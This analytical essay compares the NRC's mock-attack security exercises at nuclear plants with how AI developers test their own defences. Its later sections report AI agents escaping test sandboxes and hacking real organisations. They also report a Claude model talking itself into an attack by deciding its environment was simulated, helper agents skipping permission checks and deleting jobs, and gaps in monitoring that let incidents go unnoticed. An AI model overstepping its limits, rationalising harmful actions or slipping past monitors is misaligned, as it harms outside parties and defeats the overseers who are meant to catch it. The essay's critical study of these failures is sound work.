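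Routine inspections also caught some lapses. In 2007, NRC inspectors stationed at the Indian Point and Beaver Valley plants found inattentive guards during routine tours. After the Peach Bottom scandal, the agency had its resident inspectors at every nuclear plant make random, unannounced visits to guard posts, including at weekends and outside normal working hours, the NRC (2007) told Senator Arlen Specter. Such visits test readiness directly, but it takes many of them to show that a problem is absent. If guards are asleep 5 percent of the time when an inspector might visit, he needs 59 independent visits for a 95 percent chance of catching them at least once. He must also be able to enter without warning. At 3:40 one morning in September 2007, an NRC inspector used a new key to enter Peach Bottom's ready room, but by then the scandal was public and a supervisor was sitting inside.

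Interviews worked even less well. The four guards who came back from their rounds while he was there told him they had never seen anyone inattentive on their team. Members of the filmed team also denied knowing of any inattention when NRC inspectors questioned them after the videos came out. One NRC manager concluded that a more thorough investigation by Exelon would not have changed the outcome. He may be right that further interviews with guards who feared the consequences of talking would not have helped. But the former Wackenhut manager, who had asked the NRC not to contact him, said that if it had done so anyway, he would have named guards willing to confirm the story.

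Whistleblowers are not always right, and the NRC cannot investigate every complaint in depth. Its regional office held about 350 meetings on allegations in 2007. The former manager had reported ten other concerns in 2005, and the NRC substantiated none of those it examined. But its failure to substantiate them meant little when it relied on guards to report one another. People in a guard force know what happens on ordinary nights, which inspectors seldom see. When they describe how colleagues evade a check, the NRC should test the claim without relying on that check.

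## Why is the NRC handing the exercises to plant owners?

The NRC is handing over the exercises because the nuclear industry asked it to, and because the president ordered the agency in May 2025 to reduce burdens on plants. Officials also argue that plants are well defended and that guards learn more when the exercises aren't scored. From 2029, plant owners will run the exercises while the NRC watches. The agency's staff had recommended instead that the NRC keep leading the exercises and return to two per inspection.

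### From three exercises to none

The table shows how many mock attacks the NRC leads or observes at each power plant in a three-year cycle.

| Period | Exercises the NRC leads | Owner-run exercises the NRC observes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014–2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 2026–2028 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2029 | 0 | 1 |

In 2014, the NRC began observing an owner-run exercise to replace one it had stopped leading, so its inspectors still saw three mock attacks per cycle until the end of 2025. They now see two, and from 2029 they will see one.

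The cut to a single NRC-led exercise was under way long before the presidential order. In October 2018 the commissioners told NRC staff to plan for one such exercise, plus a closer inspection of one of the plants' own annual exercises. Staff submitted the plan in May 2019, and the commissioners took five years to approve it. Inspectors trained for the change in May 2025, and the agency completely rewrote its exercise procedure that September, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 25-032* (2025).

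The industry had proposed a complete handover even earlier, in the late 1990s. Lyman recalls that David Orrik, then the NRC's team leader, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the industry formally asked again in 2014, and the commissioners later ordered a legal analysis of the idea. Lyman writes that in 2018 the commissioners told staff not to abolish the NRC's exercises altogether.

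### What the industry asked for

The industry's chances improved in 2024 and 2025. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which led the NRC to look for savings in its inspections. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors and its security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

NEI wrote to the NRC three times that year. In March it proposed that the NRC list the features an attack should have, the plant write a scenario containing them, and the NRC approve the result. In July, ten weeks after the order, it asked the NRC to stop leading exercises at operating plants. In September it repeated that request and withdrew the March proposal. As a fallback if the NRC insisted on leading the exercises, NEI proposed that the NRC set the main features of each scenario and keep the final say, plants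 write the details, and a grading method limit how complex an attack could be.

The main argument for the July request was that NRC-led exercises duplicate those that plants already run and the NRC inspects. An NRC-led exercise also temporarily doubles a plant's security staff. The Nuclear Energy Institute estimated that a handover would save NRC inspectors and advisers thousands of hours of work. It promised that independent attack teams and NRC oversight would keep the tests rigorous.

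It also argued that the NRC already oversees emergency drills in this way, and that DOE manages its security tests similarly. The comparison with DOE is only half right, because DOE sites write the catalogue of scenarios, but DOE's inspectors choose from it and bring attackers who work for DOE. Emergency drills are a poor comparison too, because a mock attack is a good test only if the attackers try to outwit the defenders, and a simulated pipe break involves no opponent.

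### Why NRC staff wanted a second exercise

In February 2026, NRC staff turned down the industry's main request and adopted most of its fallback. They proposed that the NRC lead two exercises in a single visit and stop observing a separate owner-run exercise. They worried that a lone exercise could end quickly or test only one route, and that simulation problems would distort a larger share of what inspectors saw. If such problems ruined the only exercise, the NRC would have to return to repeat it, because the law requires the agency to evaluate every plant.

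From 2022 to 2025, 7 of the NRC's 140 exercises, or 5 percent, were indeterminate. At that rate, one inspection in 20 would produce no usable result with a single exercise, compared with one in 400 with two independent exercises. Bad weather or poor umpires could ruin both exercises, so the real advantage of a second one is smaller. The NRC also cancelled three exercises in 2025, two because of the weather and one because government funding had lapsed.

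A second exercise would add very little work for the NRC. Staff estimate about 32 hours, or one day's work for four people, because the attackers, laser equipment and military advisers would already be at the plant. With about 18 plants to inspect each year, the total would be less than 600 hours a year, under a third of one full-time job. The estimate leaves out the plant's own costs.

The industry was divided. Several companies or their representatives called the return to two exercises a potential regression and an increase in oversight. Others preferred holding two exercises in one visit to holding one in each of two visits.

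### What the commissioners decided

The commissioners approved most of the staff's proposals on April 2, but not the second exercise. They also ordered the handover, which, as Lyman points out, the staff had not offered as an option.

| | Industry, July and September 2025 | Staff, February 2026 | Commissioners, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-led exercises per cycle | None | Two | One until 2028, then none |
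| Observed owner-run exercises | Yes, in place of NRC-led ones | None | One |
| Who writes the scenario | The plant | The plant if it wishes, with NRC approval | As staff proposed, until the handover |
| Outcome labels | Opposed "pass/fail" outcomes | Remove | Remove |

The industry therefore got its second choice immediately and will get its first in 2029. In their memorandum, the NRC's commissioners cited stakeholders' feedback and the executive order as grounds for the programme as a whole. They did not explain why they had rejected the second exercise or why the NRC should stop leading exercises.

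NRC staff have until June 2028 to describe how the handover will work. In the meantime, they are to look for cheaper ways of inspecting the owner-run exercise, such as sending fewer inspectors, using more technology and checking only a sample of what the guards, attackers and umpires do. Recording the mock attack might improve on the old method, because nobody can watch all of it in person and inspectors could review the recording afterwards for details such as an attacker's odd hesitation.

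The decision covers only power plants. The two fuel facilities in Virginia and Tennessee have a separate inspection programme. Staff intend to pursue similar changes there where they consider them appropriate.

### Who writes the attack

The NRC issued its new exercise procedure on June 5, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-026* (2026). Under the approach that the commissioners approved, a plant can now write most of the attack on itself:

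1. The NRC chooses the target sets, the attackers' routes and the features of the design basis threat that the exercise will include.
2. The plant turns these into a scenario, a detailed mission narrative and a schedule for the umpires.
3. The NRC reviews the package and approves it or asks for changes.

A plant can decline, in which case the NRC writes the scenario largely as before. NRC staff expected nearly every plant to accept. They estimated that approving a plant's scenarios would take 32 hours of inspectors' time, compared with 96 hours for writing them.

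Jeremy Groom, the acting director of the NRC's reactor office, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that scenarios will be more realistic because plant owners know their buildings better than the NRC does. He is probably right, but owners who know a building well also know which attack its guards could stop most easily. The NRC limits how far they can exploit this by choosing the target and route, though owners still have a say in matters such as how the attackers break through barriers.

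Groom also promised that the NRC would continue to pick the target. The commissioners did not write this into their decision, so whether the NRC still picks it after 2028 depends on the plan that staff have yet to produce.

More people at the plant will also know the attack plan, and know it earlier. At Y-12, the inspector general had questioned whether one contractor should both plan a test and take it. NRC staff acknowledged that plants' scenarios might vary in quality, that disputes over them might need a new appeals process, and that the public might doubt the tests' independence.

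The change weakens one of three protections against conflicts of interest that NRC staff described in a background paper: scenarios written by the NRC with minimal involvement from the plant. The other two are an attack team that is independent of the plant and standard laser equipment supplied by the NRC. These will probably end in 2029, because the commissioners told staff to prepare for "moving away from" the NRC's equipment and attackers. None of the three protections applies when the NRC observes an owner-run exercise.

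Replacing the NRC's laser gear may be difficult. NRC staff had already studied whether plants could use their own gear in the agency's exercises and found that it varied too much in safety and capability. The industry also preferred to keep using the NRC's gear, and staff dropped the idea.

### A limit on the attackers

NRC staff also plan to limit how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can include. NEI is developing the scoring method, which the NRC will evaluate before using. NEI is adapting it from DOE's Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix, because the NRC and DOE plan for different threats. Staff want scenarios to focus on the features that are most likely according to intelligence, and to be ones that a private guard force could reasonably defeat.

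Some limit makes sense, because real attackers would not bring every tool and use every tactic at once. But a limit on each exercise matters more when there are fewer exercises. The real numbers are secret, but suppose the design basis threat had 20 features and each exercise could test at most eight. Two exercises per cycle could test up to 16 of them. A single exercise could test only eight, so testing all 20 would take at least three cycles, or nine years.

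NRC staff said they wanted scenarios to stay challenging, but the only threshold they described was a maximum score, which protects plants from an unfairly hard test. To protect the public from an easy test, the NRC would also need a minimum score, especially once plants run the exercises. The NRC's record of leaving capabilities out in the 1990s is a reason to worry that tests could be too easy.

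Inspectors will also stop testing some tactics in live exercises. The staff gave the example of attackers entering through "unattended openings", narrow passages through a security boundary. Simulating such an entry takes a lot of work, can put one side at an unfair disadvantage and has led to indeterminate results. Staff plan to look for these weaknesses in other inspections instead. Inspectors may be able to find them by measuring a passage and checking it for alarms, but they can't learn that way whether the guards would respond in time. The NRC is also shortening those other inspections.

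The commissioners did not vote on the scoring limit or the untested tactics. Staff only had to notify them.

### Exercises without winners

The NRC is dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and losing an exercise will no longer count as a finding against the plant. The plant must still correct its weaknesses, and inspectors will check a sample of the corrections. They can still issue findings for other deficiencies they notice.

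Staff blamed the labels for a "win or lose" attitude and for disputes over scenarios. This is plausible, since a plant that fears an official loss has good reason to argue for an easier attack and little reason to try a risky new defence. Groom hopes that without labels both sides will think about what they can learn. Staff also argued that it is unfair to penalise a plant for the result, because time-outs and other artificial features of an exercise can distort the guards' performance.

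The second argument is weaker, because the NRC could already label an exercise "indeterminate" if such problems ruined it. The guards lost eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, and each loss led only to a Green finding, which is a mild penalty. The NRC could have abolished the finding and still recorded who won. Dropping the finding and its paperwork saves about two hours per case.

Outsiders will lose one of their few measures of how well plants are protected. NRC staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would need a new format, because there would be no formal outcomes to count. The NRC introduced the new procedure in mid-2026, so 2025 is probably the last full year comparable with earlier ones. Little other information is public. The NRC removed its assessments of plants' security from its website in August 2004, and although it later restored some information, it still keeps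 the nature of any findings secret.

The NRC may also find it harder to notice if security gets worse. The commissioners told it to adjust its oversight promptly if it sees "significant declines or adverse trends". Without a record of wins and losses, inspectors would have to judge whether security is declining from the number and seriousness of the deficiencies they find. Those findings depend on how hard inspectors look, and the NRC has attributed part of an earlier fall in findings to a change in what inspectors focused on.

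### What the cut in hours covers

In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC promises to meet the same security goals with about half the resources. That figure covers all routine security inspections, including those of cybersecurity, access control and drug testing. Staff estimated that annual inspection hours per plant would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170. Force-on-force inspections account for a little over half of the reduction, falling from 131 hours a year to between 48 and 69.

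The comparison makes the cut look larger than it is, because it sets the 287 hours the NRC nominally expected to spend under the old programme against minimums for the new one. The old minimums add up to 216 hours, so the reduction between minimums is 21 to 31 percent. The estimate also assumed two NRC-led exercises and no observed one, but the commissioners chose one of each, so the actual total will differ.

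Some of the remaining hours will go to checking daily security, where exercises are bad at finding problems. Inspectors based at each plant will spend at least 16 hours a year on these checks, which include staffing levels and the condition of equipment. More checks of this kind might have helped at Peach Bottom and Y-12. Lyman objects that these inspectors are already overwhelmed and lack specialised security training. NRC staff plan to give them limited training.

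### How strong the case for a handover is

NRC staff credited plants with two decades of substantial improvement, and the guards' low loss rate supports that. But the guards were losing just as rarely in 2018, and Lyman says the commissioners refused to abolish the NRC's exercises that year. Good results therefore don't explain why the commissioners later changed their minds. The political pressure on the NRC has changed since then, which probably explains the timing better.

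When plant owners run the exercises, an honest fight in a scenario that happens to suit the guards is a likelier danger than a fixed result. Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency led commando drills at plants* reports that Lyman expects a "dog-and-pony show, akin to a professional wrestling match". That comparison goes too far, because the winner of a professional wrestling match is decided in advance and there is no evidence that plants intend to fix their results.

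Observers can also evaluate the exercises they watch. Under the old procedure, inspectors had to check that an owner-run exercise used a credible attack and realistically challenged the guards. In 2025, inspectors completed that procedure 22 times and issued six findings, almost the same rate as the five findings from 18 force-on-force inspections. However, the procedure also covered security plans and training records, so some or all of the six findings may have been unrelated to the exercises.

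The staff say that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that don't show up on paper. That is a good reason to keep holding mock attacks, but it doesn't settle who should run them, because attacks run by plant owners can reveal such weaknesses too.

They also observed that NRC teams were still finding deficiencies, including exercises that guards lost, despite many earlier inspections and exercises. This does more damage to the case for a handover, because plants hold their own exercise every year. Guards who lost to the NRC's attackers would normally have been through about three owner-run exercises since the previous NRC visit. Either those exercises had not revealed the weakness or the plant had not corrected it. NEI's claim that owner-run exercises would identify the same vulnerabilities is therefore doubtful.

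Chance could also explain some of these losses. Guards who lose 5 percent of their fights will usually win three in a row, and they may then lose the fourth even if the first three were not too easy. The NRC can investigate this because it has observed owner-run exercises since 2014. It could compare how hard the scenarios were, how vigorously the attackers fought and what weaknesses each kind of exercise exposed at the same plants. The commissioners have asked for a handover plan that draws on experience with both kinds, but did not make the handover depend on the results of such a comparison.

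Reversing the decision would be difficult. To lead exercises again, the NRC would need attackers, equipment and people who know how to plan an attack. It has already eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, according to Lyman, and the commissioners have told staff to find other work that uses security specialists' skills. Even as an observer, the NRC will need some of this expertise. DOE's shortage of it contributed to the leaked test of 2012.

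### Whether the law allows it

Lyman calls the industry's request "legally dubious". Under Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. NEI argues that the NRC can meet this requirement by observing exercises that plant owners run.

NEI has a reasonable case based on the wording of the law, which requires the NRC to conduct the evaluation but does not state that it must also conduct the exercise. An inspector who watches an owner-run exercise, questions the guards and judges the result is arguably conducting an evaluation that includes an exercise. Lyman reads the law as requiring NRC-run exercises, but this is closer to how the programme worked in 2005 than to what the text says.

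The handover is more vulnerable on conflicts of interest. The law requires the NRC to mitigate them but gives it a lot of discretion over how. A plant that writes the scenario, supplies the attackers and provides the umpires has a conflict in every part of the exercise, and the NRC's three existing protections don't apply to exercises of this kind. The agency's plan for 2029 would be easier to defend if it required attackers from outside the company and kept the choice of target with the NRC.

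The law calls for exercises to simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, so the NRC will also have to show that the scoring limit and the untested tactics reflect what is practicable, not merely what is cheaper or more comfortable for plants. The NRC's lawyers had no objection to the staff's paper, which included both changes, but their clearance does not cover the handover because the paper did not propose it.

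### The proposed security rule

In June 2026 the NRC also proposed rewriting its security regulations. The NRC (2026) says it aims to replace detailed instructions with performance standards and give plants more flexibility. It estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. More than 99 percent would go to the industry. The estimate covers the whole proposal, which also deals with drug testing, working hours and the storage of spent fuel.

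The commissioners ordered the handover separately from the proposed rule, and the agency's summary of the proposal does not mention force-on-force exercises. But the rule could change what guards have to achieve in an exercise. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that severely damage a reactor and release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Lyman explains that such an attack would not count as radiological sabotage if the expected doses to the public stayed within set limits. If this is right, attackers could destroy an entire target set in an exercise without showing that the plant had broken the rules.

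The group also warns that plants could dismiss their armed responders and rely on the local police. A realistic exercise at such a plant would have to include the police or use an assumption about how many officers would arrive and when. That assumption could decide who wins, and after 2028 the plant itself might choose it.

The NRC accepted comments on the proposal until July 27. In its 2025 report, NEI gave November 2026 as the completion date for the wider revision of the NRC's regulations. The rule was still a proposal when Lyman wrote about it on September 10, 2026.

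## How are the defences of AI developers tested today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have outsiders work on their security, but the public learns little about what they test and almost nothing about what they find. Most known failures at the two companies came to light in other ways, such as an outside tip, visible damage or another company's disclosure. Commercial testers also can't fully imitate the strongest state attackers, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet keep such attackers out.

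### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses independent assessors to evaluate its security, according to its Transparency Hub, a web page updated in July 2026. It also runs a bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws, and posts attestations and compliance documents on another site. On the Hub, Anthropic does not name the assessors or say how often they come, whether they try to break in, or what they have found.

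An attestation usually confirms that a company has certain controls and that its staff use them. This is useful, but it is more like an NRC inspector's review of a plant's plans and training records than a mock attack.

An appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls for securing the company's model weights, including a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive networks, a requirement that a second employee approve access to the weights, and a block on software that Anthropic has not approved. The appendix does not mention penetration tests.

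The same report lists the attackers that these controls are not designed to stop: state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not promise that the controls would stop the employees best placed to steal the weights. The list works like a design basis threat, but it was written by Anthropic, the company being tested.

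In its August risk report, Anthropic again listed ten controls but blacked out its caveats about six, without revealing which six, according to a security practitioner's review, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic explains in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety and security goals, that it withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time staff and board can read the complete Roadmap, as can the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

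This secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to rely on someone else to check. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy first published in 2023, has allowed the trust to request an outside review of the Risk Reports. The trust had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

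Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that on October 6, 2026, the company completed a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming". The goal concerned attempts to bypass its models' safeguards against misuse, not attempts to break into the company.

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has worked with at least one specialist firm. In April, SpecterOps (2026), a company known for simulated attacks, said it had worked with red teams and defenders at organisations including OpenAI. OpenAI had just chosen the firm for a programme that gives verified defenders access to models with advanced hacking skills. By June, SpecterOps was also a partner in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, through which it will bring OpenAI's technology to its own customers. A tester that builds part of its business on a client's products has a reason to keep that client happy, though nothing suggests that SpecterOps has softened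 a finding.

OpenAI also tests its own defences. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people worked through over 100 service areas. In the process that grew out of it, each deployed fix is independently retested. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adds that the company uses its own models to check code changes and find vulnerabilities before release. Models can search far more code than human testers can, and repeat the search after every change. But searching code can't show whether an employee would give a password to a convincing caller, or whether the security team would notice an intruder.

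| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Independent assessors (names undisclosed), bug bounty researchers, and its own models, which probe its sandboxes | Its own staff and models; SpecterOps has worked with its red teams and defenders |
| How often? | Undisclosed | Aims for a continuous process |
| What is in scope? | Undisclosed for the assessors | More than 100 service areas in one internal sprint |
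| Who sees the results? | Undisclosed | Reviewers receive evidence with each tested fix |
| What does it publish? | Attestations and compliance documents | The size of the sprint and an outline of the method |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have promised to protect their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind calls for the highest-risk models to be protected by confidential computing, which shields data while a processor works on it, but this defence would still need to be tested.

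When a developer does let outsiders see confidential information, a private contract usually sets the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the developer can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. They place the best current practice on the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They consider the two highest levels unattainable for now.

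### What the security levels ask of a test

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the US research institute RAND sorted defences into five levels by the attackers they can stop. Jeffrey Ladish (2024) explained the levels in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

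| Security level | Attackers a developer at this level can stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing emails |
| 3 | Well-resourced groups that do not work for a state |
| 4 | Less capable states, and leading states for which the developer is not a priority |
| 5 | Leading states determined to steal the weights |

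In February 2024, Ladish made what he called an informed guess that most developers were between Levels 2 and 3. That guess is now more than two years old. Anthropic currently aims to stop most non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to Level 3, but this aim doesn't show which level the company has reached.

To show that a defence belongs at a given level, testers have to attack it about as well as the attackers that level is meant to stop. According to Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Priorities*, companies can generally hire teams able to imitate persistent non-state groups and some leading hacking institutions, often at a high price. But no commercial service can fully imitate a well-resourced state, so a developer that claimed to have reached Level 5 today could not buy a test to confirm it.

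Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the testers a head start to compensate for this. They might begin with an employee's credentials, access to the building, inside knowledge of the systems, or a foothold in the network that simulates the use of an undisclosed software flaw. Even a team that can't find such a flaw can then test whether the defenders would notice and stop an attacker who had. The result depends on guessing correctly how a state would get in, so Gekker and colleagues want realistic intelligence to inform the scenario.

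They also want written specifications for tests at this level, covering these points:

- The specification should state how many person-years of expert work and how much money the test requires.
- Testers should have permission to use aggressive methods, including malicious software, deception of staff and attempts to enter buildings.
- The specification should say when testers may work without the security team's knowledge.
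- The developer should repair faults by a deadline, for example two weeks for urgent ones and four weeks for other serious ones, and the testers should then check the repairs.
- The testers should report weaknesses that they noticed but did not manage to exploit.

Existing tests often fall short of this. According to Gekker and colleagues, organisations frequently give testers too few resources, restrict their methods, or have no way to enforce repairs. The requirement to check repairs would address the problem DOE had with unrepaired faults at Los Alamos.

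The 2026 paper builds on RAND's framework, and two of its authors, Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo, also worked on the 2024 report. It is the better guide to testing because it addresses a gap that the levels left open, which is that organisations have several security frameworks to follow but few practical ways to verify that anyone meets them. There is no common standard for a Level 5 test yet.

Three of the paper's authors, including Lahav, would profit if developers took this advice, because they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-team exercises, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had affected the recommendations. The claim that no commercial service can fully imitate a leading state is easier to believe because it does little to promote Irregular's services. The call for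 longer and more expensive tests deserves more caution.

Even with unlimited money, a test team would need an unusual mix of skills. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden manipulation of AI systems, observes that people good at breaking into networks typically know little about attacks on machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may lack the methods of a state's hackers. The paper also says it is unclear how to stage a mock attack in which someone secretly corrupts the data for a model's initial training, and nobody may yet know how to test fairly for that kind of sabotage.

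### How known failures came to light

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. But some thefts may have gone undetected. Ladish argued that victims never detect most attacks by states, citing leaked US intelligence records that name many targets missing from public reports of break-ins.

Other failures have become public, most of them because Anthropic described them.

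| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Contractors used a key they should not have had to reach Anthropic's models (2026) | Outside tip |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractors' traffic (May 2025 to April 2026) | Unclear |
| An unmonitored AI agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive Anthropic computing cluster | Damage |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents had several weaknesses (February and March 2026) | Outside test |
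| OpenAI's agents broke into its research infrastructure and another company's systems (July 2026) | The other company's disclosure, followed by OpenAI's own investigation |
| Anthropic's internal test environments had various configuration errors (summer 2026) | Automated review of past tests |

The contractors worked for companies that label data for Anthropic. A few of them exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and used models that were not part of their work. One was Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem only when somebody told the company, and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get any weights or customer data.

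The filter failure lasted much longer. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where contractors help train models by rating and discussing their answers. These users generated around 133 million exchanges over eleven months without the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so there would have been no alerts even if someone had misused the models.

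Anthropic later had one of its models search the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but it reveals a weakness in how Anthropic chose what to check, because its February report had not considered these platforms a source of risk. A nuclear plant with an incomplete list of target sets has the same problem. One tester with a contractor's account could have found the gap by sending a request that the filters should have blocked.

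In the case of the deleted jobs, an employee had given an agent an open-ended task, and Anthropic did not log that employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted the jobs. Anthropic believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If it had copied files instead, there might have been no visible damage to alert anyone.

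An outside tester found only one of the failures in the table, during an exercise at Anthropic by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of METR's researchers spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and then gave Anthropic a 26-page report.

OpenAI's failure in July was the most serious of the six. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also penetrated OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

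OpenAI had in effect undergone an unplanned penetration test, and the attackers had succeeded. They started inside the company's network, which gave them an advantage over an outsider, but an intruder with a stolen staff account would have a similar one. They combined previously unknown software flaws with credentials leaked online. An ordinary penetration test could easily miss the unknown flaws, but testers routinely look for leaked credentials.

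Only one of these six failures came from an outside test, but the table can't show how many faults such tests find. When a penetration test succeeds, the tester normally reports to the client in confidence and the client repairs the fault, so the public never hears of it. Outside tips and attacks on other companies are much harder to keep quiet. Anthropic appears most often in the table because it has published more about its failures, and other developers may have had just as many.

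The cases show that both companies had serious faults their routine checks had missed. Anthropic concluded from the filter failure that it was more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

### When models under test attacked real organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that, in three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

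These tests measured the models' hacking ability rather than Anthropic's defences. But the people running them failed to keep a capable attacker inside agreed limits, which the organisers of any mock attack must do.

The three incidents involved Irregular's test environment. It should have been cut off from the internet, but somebody had configured it wrongly. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website under the same conditions. The test had a fictional target whose name happened to match a real internet address. The model had been told it had no internet access and apparently mistook the site for part of the exercise. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

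Irregular told OpenAI that other developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same environment, so one contractor's mistake had affected at least two of the leading AI companies. Developers have good reasons to share a contractor: few firms can do this work, and a firm that tests several models can compare them. But two developers that use the same firm don't get two independent checks, and an error in its methods can distort the results of both. Irregular's mistake is a reason for clients to check the firm's set-up themselves, though it doesn't show that its tests of developers' defences are poor.

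The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave models internet access during its tests so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions there. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to plant malicious code in a public software project.

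AISI noticed its incident much sooner than Anthropic noticed its first. AISI began its evaluation on July 25, detected unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity in about an hour. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed it until late July. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It is hard to prove that they never would have, but Anthropic started its review only because OpenAI had made a similar failure public.

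Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test records, and only after the tests had finished. According to rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings in August all took place in a category of traffic that its monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2 percent. If the monitor picks each exchange at random, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* harmful exchanges is 1 − 0.998^*n*, which is 2 percent for 10 harmful exchanges and 18 percent for 100. A 95 percent chance would require about 1,500, and the monitor would still have to recognise the exchange as harmful. Sampling at that rate can show what models usually do, but it is a poor way to catch a rare break-in.

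Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' behaviour. The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real. According to the congressional letter, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 correctly recognised that one action would be an attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated.

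Anthropic also says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because they happened on another company's systems. This distinction is fair, and the incidents are not evidence that Anthropic's model weights are easy to steal. But Anthropic had supplied models without their usual safeguards and had no process for checking that the contractor's environment was sealed.

Anthropic had been strengthening its security since early April. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. As with the feedback platforms, the failure occurred outside the systems the company had focused on. Anthropic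 admits that its effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, SecurityBrief US reported, and Irregular paused the affected evaluations. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to new practices. Under these practices, testers should keep the environment offline by default and verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test starts, they should have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision. They should also state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may be false. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model breaks the limits.

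These rules replace one layer of protection with several, and the check before each evaluation would probably have caught the error in Irregular's environment. OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers, and Irregular is writing a guide to running such tests safely. By August 31, Anthropic had resumed outside evaluations under the new rules, but METR's independent review of the incidents was still being planned.

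## Which weaknesses of nuclear exercises carry over to AI developers, and which do not?

Most of the weaknesses carry over, though some are easier for an AI developer to avoid. A developer can test its everyday systems often, without warning the defenders, and check the records afterwards. But hired testers can't lawfully use some of a state's best methods, a developer's systems change much faster than a nuclear plant's do, and a thief can copy the weights without removing anything. So a developer has better ways to find faults than a plant does, but a test that finds none is weaker evidence that its defences work.

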